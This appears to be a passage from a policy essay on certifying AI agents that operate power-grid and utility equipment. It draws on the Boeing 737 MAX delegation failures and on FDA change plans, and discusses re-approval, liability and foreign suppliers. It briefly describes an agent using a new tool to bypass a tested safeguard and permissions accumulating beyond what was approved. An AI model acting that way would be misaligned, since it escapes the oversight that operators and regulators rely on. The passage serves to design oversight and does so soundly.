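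An institute with 100 technical staff could not check every installation. If each assessment took one person six weeks and all 100 did nothing else for 44 weeks a year, they would complete about 730 a year. A single agent product used by 300 operators, with three model changes a year, would need 900 assessments. The work would have to be divided. An AI institute would test each model once, a specialist auditor would test the vendor's product, and the sector regulator would watch the operator's drills and make the final decision. The regulator should decide because it can order a utility to disconnect the AI, while a private auditor can only recommend this.

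### How Boeing certified part of its own aircraft

A regulator that relies on an applicant's staff may have few people of its own to oversee them, as happened in aviation. US law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate certification tasks to a manufacturer's employees, who stay on the company's payroll while acting for the regulator. Boeing had about 1,500 such employees around the time of the 737 MAX, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

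MCAS, the function that pushed the MAX's nose down in both crashes, worked by moving the horizontal tail. Early in certification, it could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low-speed flight and raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training had assessed the earlier, weaker version. They told the Transportation Department's inspector general that they hadn't known about the change.

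Boeing also had evidence against its own assumptions. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond to this kind of malfunction within four seconds. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten and judged the result catastrophic. House of Representatives investigators found that Boeing had not told the FAA about the test result. Regulators grounded the aircraft in March 2019, after the second crash, and the FAA kept it grounded for 20 months. Congress then required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and prohibited them from interfering with employees who act for the FAA.

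The same thing could happen to a network operator's certificate. A vendor could widen an agent's permissions after the assessment and call the change minor, or leave a slow drill out of the file. Delegation can work, since commercial aviation became extremely safe while using it, but only if the regulator learns about changes and has enough staff to question them.

The switching agent differs from MCAS in ways that limit the comparison. MCAS followed simple written rules, so an engineer at the regulator who knew its new limit and its dependence on one sensor could have worked out the danger. An assessor with every document about the agent might still be unable to predict its plans. Boeing was also responsible for the whole aircraft, whereas three companies share responsibility for the agent. Airlines could fly other planes during the grounding, but a utility that had let its planners go would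 have nothing to replace the agent with.

### What goes out of date

Equipment ages in a way that engineers can calculate. Suppose a disconnect switch develops a hidden fault once in 50 years on average, and only a test reveals it. If λ is the fault rate and T the time between tests, the switch has been broken for half the interval, on average, when a fault comes to light. The chance that it is broken when someone needs it is therefore about:

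λ × T / 2

With yearly tests, that is 0.02 × 1 / 2, or 1 in 100. Monthly tests reduce it to 1 in 1,200, and testing only every five years raises it to 1 in 20. So the certificate for the switch can last for years if the operator keeps testing on schedule.

A changed instruction can alter an agent's behaviour overnight, even though software doesn't wear out. For example, adding "avoid unnecessary delays" to its standing instructions might make the agent slower to stop. A new tool can let the agent bypass a safeguard that engineers tested without that tool. A new attack can invalidate the evidence even when the operator has changed nothing, because earlier tests covered only attacks known at the time.

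Small changes also accumulate. Reviewers check each change by itself, so perhaps nobody notices how far the whole arrangement has drifted. If the operator granted its agent one harmless permission a month, each could pass review, but after a year the twelve together could allow something that nobody would have approved at the start. Carlucci and colleagues found that AI companies' public documents name the controls that enforce access rules but not who writes the rules.

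### Re-approval or a change plan

Under the strictest rule, any change would void the certificate until an assessor had approved the new version. There is a good argument for applying this rule to neural networks, because retraining can change the output for any input, and the company that decides whether a change is "minor" benefits from calling it that. The rule need not leave operators permanently waiting for approval. Suppose the developer releases a model every three months and supports each for a year, and approval takes four months. The operator could have every second release reviewed, which means two reviews a year, and always have a supported, approved model in service.

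The strict rule is most dangerous when the change is a security fix. Suppose attackers have a 2% chance each week of exploiting a known flaw. An eight-week review would give them about a 15% chance of succeeding before the fix is installed. If the fix had a 1% chance of disabling a safeguard, and the two failures were equally harmful, waiting would be much worse than installing the fix immediately.

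Medical regulators have a possible compromise. The US Food and Drug Administration can approve an AI device together with a plan for changing it. The manufacturer states which changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what harm they could cause. It can then make those changes without a new application, but anything outside the plan needs one. An infrastructure version might look like this:

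| Change | What must happen | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly retraining of the controller, same inputs and outputs | Repeat the proof, replay old records, then run for two weeks with outputs disconnected | The operator, with later spot checks |
| New instructions for the agent, same permissions | Repeat the stop-order and planted-mistake tests | The operator, with later spot checks |
| New tool or permission for the agent | Repeat the threat modelling and the affected tests | The outside assessor |
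| New model behind the agent | Repeat all behaviour tests, with drafting only until it passes | The outside assessor |
| New guard threshold or disconnect switch | Review the whole safety case | The regulator |
| Urgent security fix | Install it at once, reduce the AI's permissions and finish the tests within ten days | The operator, then the outside assessor |

The last row works only if the operator can manage without the AI for a few days. The conventional regulators can control the voltage while engineers test a patched controller. Without a working fallback, an operator would have to choose between running the unpatched controller and running the untested one.

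A change plan can fail as the MAX certification did if the vendor decides which row applies and nobody checks. The vendor should therefore report every change, including those it may make alone. The certificate should also expire after about a year, whatever has changed, so that an assessor reviews the accumulated changes together.

### AI that nobody decided to install

These procedures begin when someone applies, but an operator can end up using AI without deciding to deploy it. Suppose a routine update adds an AI assistant to the operator's maintenance software. The assistant summarises tickets and fills in missing switch numbers, which planners copy into switching plans. Nobody bought an AI product or wrote a safety case, yet an AI error can now affect the operation of a breaker. The operator would also omit the assistant from any report to a regulator, such as the one New York now requires,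 because it doesn't know the assistant is there.

An operator can reduce this risk by using its contracts to require suppliers to announce new AI features in advance and deliver them switched off. Engineers could also block connections from the control network to outside AI services. Blocking connections would not catch a small model built into a device, so engineers should also compare the device's behaviour before and after each update. The duty to seek approval should begin when a component gains influence over equipment or safety-relevant records, whatever the supplier calls it.

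Purchasing may be the last point at which an operator has much leverage over a vendor. Aqrawi-Whitcomb (2026), in *Managing the AI Future*, argues this for public institutions that work under fiscal pressure or attack, such as those in Iraq's Kurdistan Region. She would require four things before a contract is signed: a sheet describing the system's data and limits, a log of its decisions, a protocol naming who can override or reverse them, and a plan for working with poor data or connections. She warns that longer lists may exclude all but the largest vendors and produce paperwork without protecting anyone.

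### Liability, small operators and foreign suppliers

A certificate should not settle who is liable if a certified system blacks out a city. Companies with complete immunity would have little reason to look for new faults, though few would apply for a certificate that had no legal weight. Under SB 813, a court may consider an audit done to the identified standards but need not treat it as conclusive, which seems about right. Europe's new product liability rules, for products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and let courts presume a defect when a manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence. This gives developers a reason to keep test records they can disclose, but only individuals can claim under those rules, so the network operator would have to rely on its contracts.

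An assessment costs small operators more per customer. If one costs $300,000, the invented operator pays 75 cents for each of its 400,000 customers, but a water company with 3,000 customers pays $100 for each. Small operators could share the part of the assessment that is the same everywhere. The vendor would pay for one assessment of the product, and each operator would add its own drills, permissions and fallback test. A certificate for the product alone wouldn't be enough, because it can't show that a two-person night shift in a particular town can take over.

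Foreign suppliers are harder to assess. A European regulator can inspect a European utility but can't compel a developer in California to open its training records, so it has to rely on contracts, on an American assessor or on its power to keep the product off the European market. A foreign government can also withdraw access. The US order of June 2026 on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covered all foreign nationals, so a European assessor in the middle of testing either model would have lost access to it, as customers did. A regulator could require the supplier to keep the approved version and its test records with an independent custodian in the operator's country, but a developer of a leading model may refuse to let its weights leave its datacentres. The utility would then have to use another model or do the work without one.
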